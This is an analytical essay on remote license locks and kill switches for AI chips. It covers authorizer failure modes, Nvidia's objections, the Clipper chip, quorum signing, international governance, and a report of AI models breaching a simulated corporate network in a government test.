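A license lock that works perfectly can still stop chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. In the published license designs, every chip needs an authorizer to keep signing licenses, so one failure at the authorizer could affect them all. Nobody runs such a scheme yet, so any estimate of the damage has to use a hypothetical one. Suppose a single authorizer with one signing key licenses all 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Each license lasts seven days, no chip has a spare license, and the licenses expire evenly through the week.

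### How many chips would stop, and how soon

| Failure | Chips that stop | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the signing key | None at first | – |
| Somebody deletes every copy of the key | 20 million | 2.9 million a day, and all within a week |
| A site with 100,000 chips loses its connection | 100,000 | About 600 an hour, or all at once if the power fails too |
| The authorizer wrongly refuses one renewal in a thousand | 20,000 each week | As each license expires |
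| A dishonest employee misuses the key | Anywhere from none to 20 million | Within a week, if the employee deletes the key |
| A faulty update rejects valid licenses | 2 million on the first day, if a tenth of owners install it | When each chip restarts |
| An extortionist locks the authorizer out of its systems | 20 million | Within a week |
| A government refuses renewals to a country with 15 percent of the chips | 3 million | Within a week |

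A thief who steals the key used to license chips can license anyone's, including smuggled ones, which mainly threatens the limit on training. A stolen key for a stop command would be much more dangerous for lawful users, because the thief could shut down every connected chip within seconds.

A thief might still use a license key against lawful owners. The firmware design that Petrie published in 2024 accepts a license only if its ID is higher than the last one used, but it doesn't limit how much higher. If the thief broke into the servers that distribute licenses and sent a chip a license with the highest possible ID, the real authorizer would have no valid ID left for the next license. A limit on the size of the jump would prevent this.

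If someone deleted the authorizer's private key, how long the chips stayed off would depend on the design. The 2024 design keeps the authorizer's public key in the firmware, so the chipmaker could sign an update containing a new one. The 2025 embedded off-switch builds the public key into its wiring, so no one can replace it later. Petrie acknowledges that destroying the private keys would permanently disable those chips.

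When a site loses its connection, its work can fail well before most of its chips stop. A training run on 29,000 chips would lose about 170 chips an hour and halt once it ran out of spare machines. A power cut is worse because chips in both designs lose their unused allowance when they switch off. If a storm cut a site's power and network together, chips with the embedded switch would stay off after the power returned, however long their licenses had been. Chips with the firmware license could restart if they had a spare license in memory.

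Mistaken license refusals would probably be the most common failure. Some would come from gaps in the registry, such as a replacement chip that could never get a license because nobody had recorded its device ID. An error about a whole company could stop all its chips within a week, and the company would have only the days left on its licenses to appeal.

Insiders are a risk at the chipmaker as well as at the authorizer. Petrie considers an employee who plants a backdoor in the firmware or produces a modified version that appears legitimate. An honest mistake in an update could do as much harm. Rollback protection would make such a mistake harder to undo, since owners could not return to the old version once the update had raised the chip's version counter. The chipmaker could reduce the damage by sending each update to 1 percent of chips first and raising the counter only after those chips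 had renewed their licenses.

Expiring licenses would also give an extortionist a deadline to exploit. If each chip cost as much as an H100 and lasted four years, idling 20 million of them would waste about $465 million a day, not counting the loss of the services that ran on them. In a war, an enemy could try to idle the chips by destroying the authorizer's offices and backups.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

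The best-known objection to remote kill switches is NVIDIA's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It makes several claims, some much stronger than others.

Nvidia first points out that its GPUs are widely used, from CT scanners and air-traffic radar to self-driving cars. A switch on every GPU would put all of these at risk. The published license designs are for AI chips, and most registry proposals leave out consumer GPUs, so the GPU inside a hospital scanner would probably need no license. But a hospital that analyzed its scans on rented data-center chips would still depend on the authorizer to license those chips.

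Nvidia objects to disabling GPUs remotely "without user knowledge and consent" and argues that no secret backdoor is a "good" one. Both objections apply to a secret stop command, but not to an operating license that users know about, which CNAS describes as "consistent and predictable to the end user."

Nvidia's claim that kill switches "create single points of failure" is much more convincing. Nvidia contrasts them with defense in depth, which means layering safeguards so that no one flaw can shut down a system. A scheme with one key lacks that protection, since deleting it could stop 20 million chips. Chipmakers already have a comparable weak point in the keys that sign their firmware. Owners can decline a suspicious firmware update, but if they declined to renew a license, they could no longer use the chip.

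Nvidia also argues that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them, and cites the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors. A license check gives nobody access to the owner's data, so it is not a flaw of that kind, but it would add circuits or code that could contain one.

Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, but calls a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. An embedded off-switch is permanent, but a firmware license isn't, because the chipmaker can update it. The parking brake comparison fits a stop command, which can take effect at any moment. It fits a license less well, because the owner knows when the current license will run out, though the owner still depends on someone else to renew it.

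NVIDIA has since moved away from purely optional software by making Fleet Intelligence, its location-checking tool, compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, the US government's 1993 encryption device, as historical evidence. AT&T had announced a telephone encryption device in 1992, and the government worried that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, and AT&T agreed to use it. Matt Blaze was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs at the time.

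The system, called key escrow, gave investigators a way to decrypt calls:

1. Each chip had its own secret key. Two escrow agencies each held one share of a copy, and neither share was enough on its own.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit packet called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for that call in encrypted form, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting an invalid packet.
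3. Investigators with a wiretap could open the packet using a key common to all Clipper chips, read the serial number, and ask the agencies for their shares.
4. The two shares together produced the chip's secret key, which unlocked the key for the call.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes a design that relied on a classified cipher and tamper-resistant hardware. To stop users from leaving out the packet meant to hold the call's key, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid packet. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's secret key, so it could only test the packet's checksum and could not check whether the key inside was the real one.

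A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze found that a user could try random packets until the chip accepted one, which took about that many attempts. The call would then be fully encrypted, but the packet would be useless to investigators. In *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, an AT&T researcher posting as smb (1994) distinguished this method, which worked even with an ordinary device at the other end, from a less interesting trick that works only between two altered devices.

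NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that the technology had met its "basic design objective" and that companies were free not to use it. Few companies used it, and only AT&T produced a full product. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung found further attacks on Clipper and on rival escrow designs, so the short checksum was not the only problem.

The flaw that Blaze found let people keep the strong encryption while escaping the government's access, so the closest parallel is an owner who defeats a license lock. It did not endanger lawful users. Nvidia summarized the flaws as letting malicious parties "tamper with the software," which does not match Blaze's finding.

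An openly documented license would avoid several of Clipper's faults. The authorizer would have no key to anyone's data, so a thief who broke into its systems could not use them to read an owner's messages or copy a model. A chip can check a full modern digital signature without knowing any secret, so the license would not need a short checksum. Outsiders could also examine the whole design. Blaze found Clipper's flaw about a year after the announcement, while most of the details were still classified, because the NSA lent him a test card and let him publish. Petrie wants researchers outside the chip companies to attack the firmware license before anyone relies on it.

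Clipper is good evidence that a government can design a control badly and fail to attract users, but it is little evidence of how often an authorizer would disable lawful users by accident, because Clipper had no power to disable anyone. If somebody had destroyed the escrow agencies' keys, investigators would have lost their wiretaps and everyone's calls would have gone through as usual, whereas destroying an authorizer's keys would stop the chips.

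### Dividing the keys

To avoid a single point of failure, the designers propose using more than one key and guarding each one well. Petrie would keep the keys in hardware security modules, which are hardened devices that sign data without releasing the key. Encrypted backups in several places would make the keys much harder to delete, but each backup could also be stolen. Even with the modules, an intruder who controls the computer that sends them requests may be able to get licenses signed without taking the key.

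In a quorum, several parties hold separate keys, and a license is valid only if enough of them sign it. Take five key holders, any three of whom can issue a license, and suppose each key has an independent 2 percent chance of theft in a year:

- Exactly three stolen: 10 × 0.02^3 × 0.98^2 ≈ 0.0000768
- Exactly four stolen: 5 × 0.02^4 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0000008
- All five stolen: 0.02^5 ≈ 0.000000003
- Total ≈ 0.000078, or about 0.008 percent

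The 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The result is about 1 chance in 13,000 a year, compared with 1 in 50 for a single key.

The quorum also protects against lost keys, because any three surviving keys are enough. Requiring more signatures makes theft less dangerous but loss more dangerous. If each key also had an independent 2 percent chance of being lost, the yearly risks would be:

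| Signatures required | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that too few keys survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6 percent | 0.0000003 percent |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38 percent | 0.00008 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008 percent | 0.008 percent |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008 percent | 0.38 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 percent | 9.6 percent |

Petrie suggested in 2024 that two-thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign. With five regulators, that would mean four signatures. Without backups, the chance of losing too many keys to reach four signatures would be about 1 in 260 each year. Requiring three out of five looks like the better choice for the embedded switch, where the loss would be permanent.

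These figures all assume that the thefts are independent. If the five key holders run the same signing software, an attacker who finds one flaw in it can take all five keys. Suppose a quarter of each key's 2 percent risk comes from such a shared flaw. The chance of losing at least three keys is then about 0.5 percent, roughly 65 times what it would be if the thefts were independent. To get most of the benefit of a quorum, the key holders would need different software, different suppliers of security modules and separate staff.

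Shared information causes a similar problem. If all five key holders consult the same registry and one of its entries is wrong, they will all refuse the same lawful owner, even if they are honest.

Petrie also proposes separate keys for different batches of chips. With 20 batches of a million chips, losing one key would stop 5 percent of the chips instead of all of them. But if each key still had a 2 percent yearly chance of theft, the chance that at least one is stolen in a year would be 33 percent. Batches of a million are also too large to protect a limit on training, since a million H100s could complete 34 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 100 days, all at the same time. Keeping each batch below the 29,000 chips needed for one run would take about 690 keys. Batch keys would therefore limit accidental shutdowns better than they would limit the damage from theft.

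### AI models that break into networks

The 2 percent figure is only an illustration, and the real risk is probably rising. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, even though the testers had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 each. In April, the first model to complete an easier, weakly defended network did so in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

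An authorizer could not keep its keys offline in a vault. Weekly licenses for 20 million chips would average 33 a second, and the embedded switch needs thousands of signatures for each chip. Computers would have to approve most requests automatically, so the security modules that hold the keys would be connected to a network that an intruder could try to enter.

AISI's test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. The result is therefore stronger evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one from outside. Neither news account mentions an attempt to misuse or extract a key held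 in a security module.

Other evidence suggests that strong defenses still help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, but none of those rated "Elite." The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but all of them exploited known weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A careful authorizer could fix known weaknesses, but that might not be enough against the Astra models, which did original security research and built their own tools during AISI's test.

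A quorum's advantage shrinks quickly as attackers improve. If the yearly chance of theft rose from 2 to 10 percent for each key, the chance of losing three or more out of five would rise about 110-fold, to 0.9 percent. At 20 percent per key, it would be 5.8 percent. One attacker could also use the same model to attack all five key holders. One attempt on each would total $840 at the median cost in AISI's test. The key holders could use similar models to find their own weaknesses first, but they would have to repeat this with every new generation of models.

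### Surviving outages and cutting off quickly

Quorums and guarded keys do not help a data center that has lost its connection. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, but a chip receives no new license whether the connection is down or the authorizer has refused one, so it has to respond the same way to both. A chip that can run through a week-long outage can also run for a week after the authorizer deliberately cuts it off.

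A seven-day license does not guarantee even that much protection. If chips renew only when their licenses expire, an outage of one day stops a seventh of them. To survive any outage of up to a week, each chip must always have at least a week of allowance left. It could do this by adding a new seven-day license whenever seven days remained, which would give it between 7 and 14 days at any time. The same method works for other lengths:

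| Longest outage that stops no chip | How long chips run after a cutoff | Most work that 100,000 H100s could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 to 2 days | 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 days | 3 to 6 days | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 7 days | 7 to 14 days | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 15 days | 15 to 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

With 15 days of protection, the remaining work is enough for a whole run of 10^26 FLOP.

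Emergency delivery of licenses makes shorter licenses safer. Petrie suggests satellite links, or couriers who carry the data on storage devices. If a courier could always make the trip in two days, a chip would need only about two days of allowance in reserve, even if the network stayed down for a month. For 100,000 chips with 1,000 security blocks each, the courier would take 1.6 gigabytes of nonces to the authorizer and bring back about 6.4 gigabytes of signatures, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive. But if the chips lost power before the courier returned, they would generate new nonces and the licenses would be useless. A war or a natural disaster could also delay the courier.

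The conflict hardly arises for a hospital or university with 100 H100s, which could do only about 10^23 FLOP during a one-month license. It mainly affects the owners of the largest clusters, who would have to pay for backup connections and for staff to restore them at any hour.

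## Who would hold the switch and who would accept it

A lost connection can stop licensed chips by accident, and an authorizer can stop them on purpose by refusing to sign. In both cases the owner can only wait or appeal, so a company about to spend a billion dollars on chips would care a great deal who the authorizer was. In 2025, China's government objected to an American chip merely on suspicion that somebody could turn it off.

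### Four possible authorizers

The chipmaker is the easiest choice technically, because it already signs the firmware. It could disable a customer's chips over an unpaid bill or a resale it disliked, or let old chips expire to make their owners buy new ones. Contracts, antitrust law and competitors would restrain it somewhat, but a customer who has already bought the chips can't change suppliers without replacing them. Foreign buyers would also worry that the US government could order an American company to disable their chips.

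The US government might not trust the chipmaker either. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*, reports that the House committee on China accuses Nvidia of making such an agreement and of systematically neglecting US security concerns. These claims are not established, but Congress would hardly let a company it suspected of favoring a rival control the switch.

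A national regulator would have the force of law behind it. The Pause Button, a system Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for halting large training runs, would let the authorizer refuse renewals if a chip moved to a prohibited country, had links to a banned user or came under new export controls. Under the last condition, an owner who had done nothing wrong could lose the use of legally bought chips.

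A US rule of November 2026 lists five countries, including Malaysia, as posing an "unacceptable risk of diversion," according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The rule restricts new shipments, but chips already in those countries keep working. If those chips had needed American operating licenses, the same decision could have stopped them within weeks. Courts and voters restrain a regulator at home, but a data-center owner in Kuala Lumpur cannot vote in US elections and might struggle to sue in US courts. The main restraint abroad would be commercial, since each cutoff would give other foreign buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

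A group of allied states could require several members to agree before anyone loses a license. Ansari notes that Belfield has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members with large data centers would probably be wary of setting a precedent for revoking licenses. But allies tend to have the same rivals, so the requirement would protect a buyer in Japan much better than one in China. A buyer in Brazil would depend on several foreign governments instead of one.

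An international body would have the broadest claim to speak for everyone. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the organization that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as models for an oversight body. Both mainly inspect and report, and neither can switch off a reactor or a factory. A body that could stop chips in every member state would have more direct power than either. The treaty and its voting rules would restrain that power, but they could also cause deadlock. A deadlock over renewals would stop chips, while reactors keep running even if members can't agree on an inspection report. Powerful states would be especially reluctant to accept that risk.

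### China's accusation against Nvidia

In April 2025, the United States restricted the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors’*. The United States reversed the decision in July. On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain backdoors that let manufacturers control devices remotely.

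Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and asked it for explanations and proof, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking features on exported chips, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature.

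Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them," according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. In August, Nvidia issued a longer statement against kill switches.

| What the regulator said or implied | What public evidence shows |
|---|---|
| US lawmakers wanted tracking on exported chips | True, since the Chip Security Act was already before Congress |
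| Nvidia had mature tracking technology | Partly supported later, when Nvidia demonstrated location software in private |
| Nvidia had mature remote-shutdown technology | No known evidence |
| The H20 contained a backdoor | No known evidence |

CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* also found no public evidence for the accusation at the time. Even if the shutdown technology had been mature, that would not show that Nvidia had put it on the H20.

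Outsiders cannot verify Nvidia's denial because they cannot fully inspect its chips or firmware. Chinese officials could also point to earlier cases. According to CPO Magazine, the American security firm RSA accepted a $10 million contract to include Dual EC, a component from the National Security Agency, in some products. Researchers have long suspected that the agency deliberately weakened Dual EC.

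The summons was not a formal penalty. The largest company fine that Geopolitechs lists is 500,000 yuan, about the price of two H100s. Informal pressure mattered much more. By mid-August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

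In 2026 attention turned to the more powerful H200, which Washington had agreed to license case by case. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was then considering purchases of 200,000 chips, less than half of what Chinese companies had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*).

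ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), US licenses reportedly allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most have to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the H100's release price, that would be about 70,000 chips. In November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them.

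It is hard to say how many sales the accusation cost Nvidia, because Beijing also wanted to help its own chipmakers and Washington imposed limits too. Geopolitechs adds that Chinese skepticism about the H20 had risen after US officials publicly called it a "fourth-generation" chip. But Chinese companies were less reluctant than their government. They asked for more than 400,000 H200s a year after the summons, so they apparently wanted computing power much more than they worried about a hidden switch.

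### How buyers treated other suspect equipment

China's 2023 review of Micron, the American memory-chip maker, shows how official suspicion of a supplier can spread to its customers. The same internet regulator opened the review on March 31 and announced on May 21 that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and Geopolitechs reports that companies outside the ruling also became very cautious about buying them. The case is only a partial parallel because the regulator's stated concern was security vulnerabilities, not remote shutdown.

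A closer case comes from Norway, where Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong in 2025. It found that Yutong could reach the bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network and could, in theory, stop the bus. Ruter did not find that Yutong had ever done so. It kept the buses, set stricter security requirements for future purchases and began work on firewalls to keep control local, though a firewall would not help against an expiring license.

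### Sovereignty and rival chips

A country that ran its banks, hospitals and ministries on licensed chips would depend on the authorizer to keep them running, and a foreign authorizer could exploit this in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. Most countries already depend on American chip designs and Taiwanese factories, but an authorizer could also disable the chips they already have, which an exporter cannot do by refusing a sale. The many countries that cannot make AI chips and would have no say in who gets a license therefore have a strong reason to object.

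Critics also claim that such controls would speed up rival chip production. NVIDIA warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology." According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jensen Huang, who resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive in November 2026, had said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country." Both NVIDIA and Huang had sales at stake.

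China's own conduct is better evidence. In a July 2025 warning, the Ministry of State Security suggested that people in sensitive positions use domestic chips and operating systems. James reported that Chinese chips dominated the home market by August 2026.

Since 2022, US export controls have given China a strong reason to develop its own chips, even without a kill switch. Yet in 2025 Huawei still had only a small share of the world's AI computing capacity, and smugglers went to great trouble to bring in Nvidia's chips. This suggests that Huawei was limited more by production than by demand. A kill switch on American chips would increase demand for Huawei's, but Huawei would need time to add factories. Over several years, the extra sales could help pay for them.

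Nobody has sold an AI chip with an operating license, so the claim has not been tested directly. Much would depend on the buyer's alternatives. A Malaysian company that could otherwise get no advanced chips might accept a license, but one that could buy an unlocked Nvidia chip probably would not. If the United States required operating licenses on all the AI chips it exports, it would remove the unlocked option and make a reliable Chinese supplier more attractive.

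### Designs for an international agreement

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their Pause Button to a tax system. Withholding licenses from a forbidden training run is like deducting payroll tax before workers receive their wages, and later inspections, like tax audits, are meant to find violations that the licensing missed. Their system combines hardware controls, records of where chips are, and legal limits on production and sale, and they argue that it would probably collapse without any one of these. They leave open whether a national regulator or a treaty body should issue the licenses, which rival states would probably argue about more than the technology.

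*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines agreements built around the guarantee processor, the smaller processor that would check an AI chip's work. In a verification agreement, states would use it to prove they were following common rules. Nobody could switch off a member's chips, but other members could retaliate if a state cheated or stopped providing proof.

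In a ruleset agreement, the chips would enforce the rules. They might block training of a model above a set size unless it had passed certain safety checks. All or most of the member states would have to sign any change to the rules, so a state could not suddenly remove the limits on its chips by leaving the agreement. But it could gradually escape the rules by making new chips without the processor.

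Operating licenses would add case-by-case decisions to either kind of agreement. One narrow use, dealing with chips reported lost, seems especially promising. If a state said it had lost 50,000 chips, other states might suspect it had hidden them. Refusing licenses for those chips would reassure the other states without hurting any lawful owner.

Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to ask whether rivals would keep such an agreement. Suppose each values the current balance of power at 1 and winning an AI race at 1.5, and counts both losing and a catastrophe as 0. A state that breaks the agreement first has a 75 percent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs:

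- 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, the expected value of breaking the agreement if racing carries no risk of catastrophe
- 1.125 × (1 − c) < 1 if c, the chance of catastrophe, is above about 11 percent

Staying in the agreement is then the better choice if the race carries more than an 11 percent risk of catastrophe, close to the 10 percent that Aarne and Petrie obtain. But if the first state to break the agreement had a 95 percent chance of winning, the risk would have to exceed about 30 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how soon others would notice and respond.

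Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset, because its members could respond to cheating immediately. Under a ruleset, a state might secretly learn to break the locks while everyone else's chips were still bound. It could then block an update that fixed the flaw by withholding its signature.

The parties would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs each build a guarantee processor for every device. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc could secretly loosen the rules. But a bloc that hid a flaw in its own processor might be able to make the outputs differ on purpose, which would amount to a kill switch.

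### When two rivals hold the keys

Suppose the United States and China each hold one signing key, and a license needs both signatures. Each country could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. Because the United States has about five times China's GPU cluster performance, it would lose far more capacity if both refused. China could reduce its loss by keeping Huawei's chips outside the scheme.

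Aarne and Petrie see this leverage as useful because a country that was falling behind could demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. They do not expect anyone to use the veto regularly, and they compare it to the threats of mutual sabotage proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but without the physical destruction. The threat would be believable only if the country making it were willing to lose its own licensed chips too, since the other country could retaliate within the same license period.

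If either signature is enough, each country can license its own chips indefinitely and neither can restrain the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest a version of this rule as protection against abuse, because an owner would lose the use of its chips only if every major state refused to license them. The rule would work against a criminal group that no government protected, but not against a training run that one of the governments supported, which is the case a treaty between rivals most needs to cover.

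More key holders do not solve the problem if they vote in blocs. Take five states, three allied with one rival and two with the other, counting the rivals themselves:

| Signatures required for a license | What the blocs can do |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 of 5 | Each can license its own chips, so neither can restrain the other |
| 3 of 5 | The larger bloc can license its own chips and stop the smaller bloc's |
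| 4 or 5 of 5 | Each can stop the other's chips |

With two states on each side and one neutral state, a three-signature rule would give the neutral state the deciding vote on every license. Both sides would then have good reason to bribe or threaten it.

It might be better to limit what a key holder's refusal can stop. Aarne and Petrie suggest using the baseline ruleset, the list of uses a chip always allows, as a backstop. A dispute between the key holders could then halt frontier training without stopping a hospital from analyzing scans. The veto could also be limited to training runs that go beyond existing models, but this would be harder to build because the hardware would have to recognize such runs.

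### Abuse at home

A government would also gain power over its own companies. An authorizer could renew a large firm's licenses automatically while questioning every request from a smaller competitor. Even if the authorizer were impartial, a firm with a hundred compliance lawyers would satisfy it more easily than a startup with none. Officials might also charge for renewals. Technopolis News reports that the H200 arrangement let the US government collect a 25 percent tariff on sales to China.

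Critics of the government would be vulnerable too. Officials could threaten an AI company whose executives opposed them, or a cloud company that hosted a hostile newspaper. A few "technical delays" could do nearly as much damage as openly refusing a license. A location lock would make it harder for officials to single anyone out. Aarne and Petrie point out that whoever ran its landmark servers could decide where chips work, but not whose chips work there. Officials could still shut down all the chips in a city or region.

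Aarne and Petrie would restrict the system to genuine threats to international security, write that limit into national laws or even constitutions, and keep enforcement hardware out of personal devices. They also argue that governments frightened enough to build such a system would impose some oversight anyway, and that this system could be more open and less intrusive than the alternatives. That is a reasonable argument for choosing verification over surveillance, but a weaker one for giving officials a switch.

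The law would have to specify which violations justify a cutoff and require written reasons for every refusal. It would also have to treat a long delay as a refusal, or the owner might have nothing to challenge. Chinese buyers were in a similar position in 2025, when officials discouraged H20 purchases through notices instead of a formal ban.

Courts are slow compared with licenses that expire in days. If an H100 costs $34,000 and lasts four years, idling 29,000 of them wastes about $675,000 a day, so an owner who waited 60 days for a ruling would lose some $40 million even after winning. If the chips kept running during those 60 days, the ruling could come too late for the authorizer to stop the training, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

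A special court that ruled within ten days could usually hear the case before the cutoff. With one-day licenses, the authorizer could keep renewing during the hearing and still stop the 29-day run, if the run was no more than about 60 percent complete when the case began. For a run closer to the end, the authorizer might have to stop the chips first and defend the decision afterward. Wrongly stopping 29,000 chips for ten days would cost the owner nearly $7 million, and a duty to pay compensation would give officials a reason to check their evidence before refusing a license.
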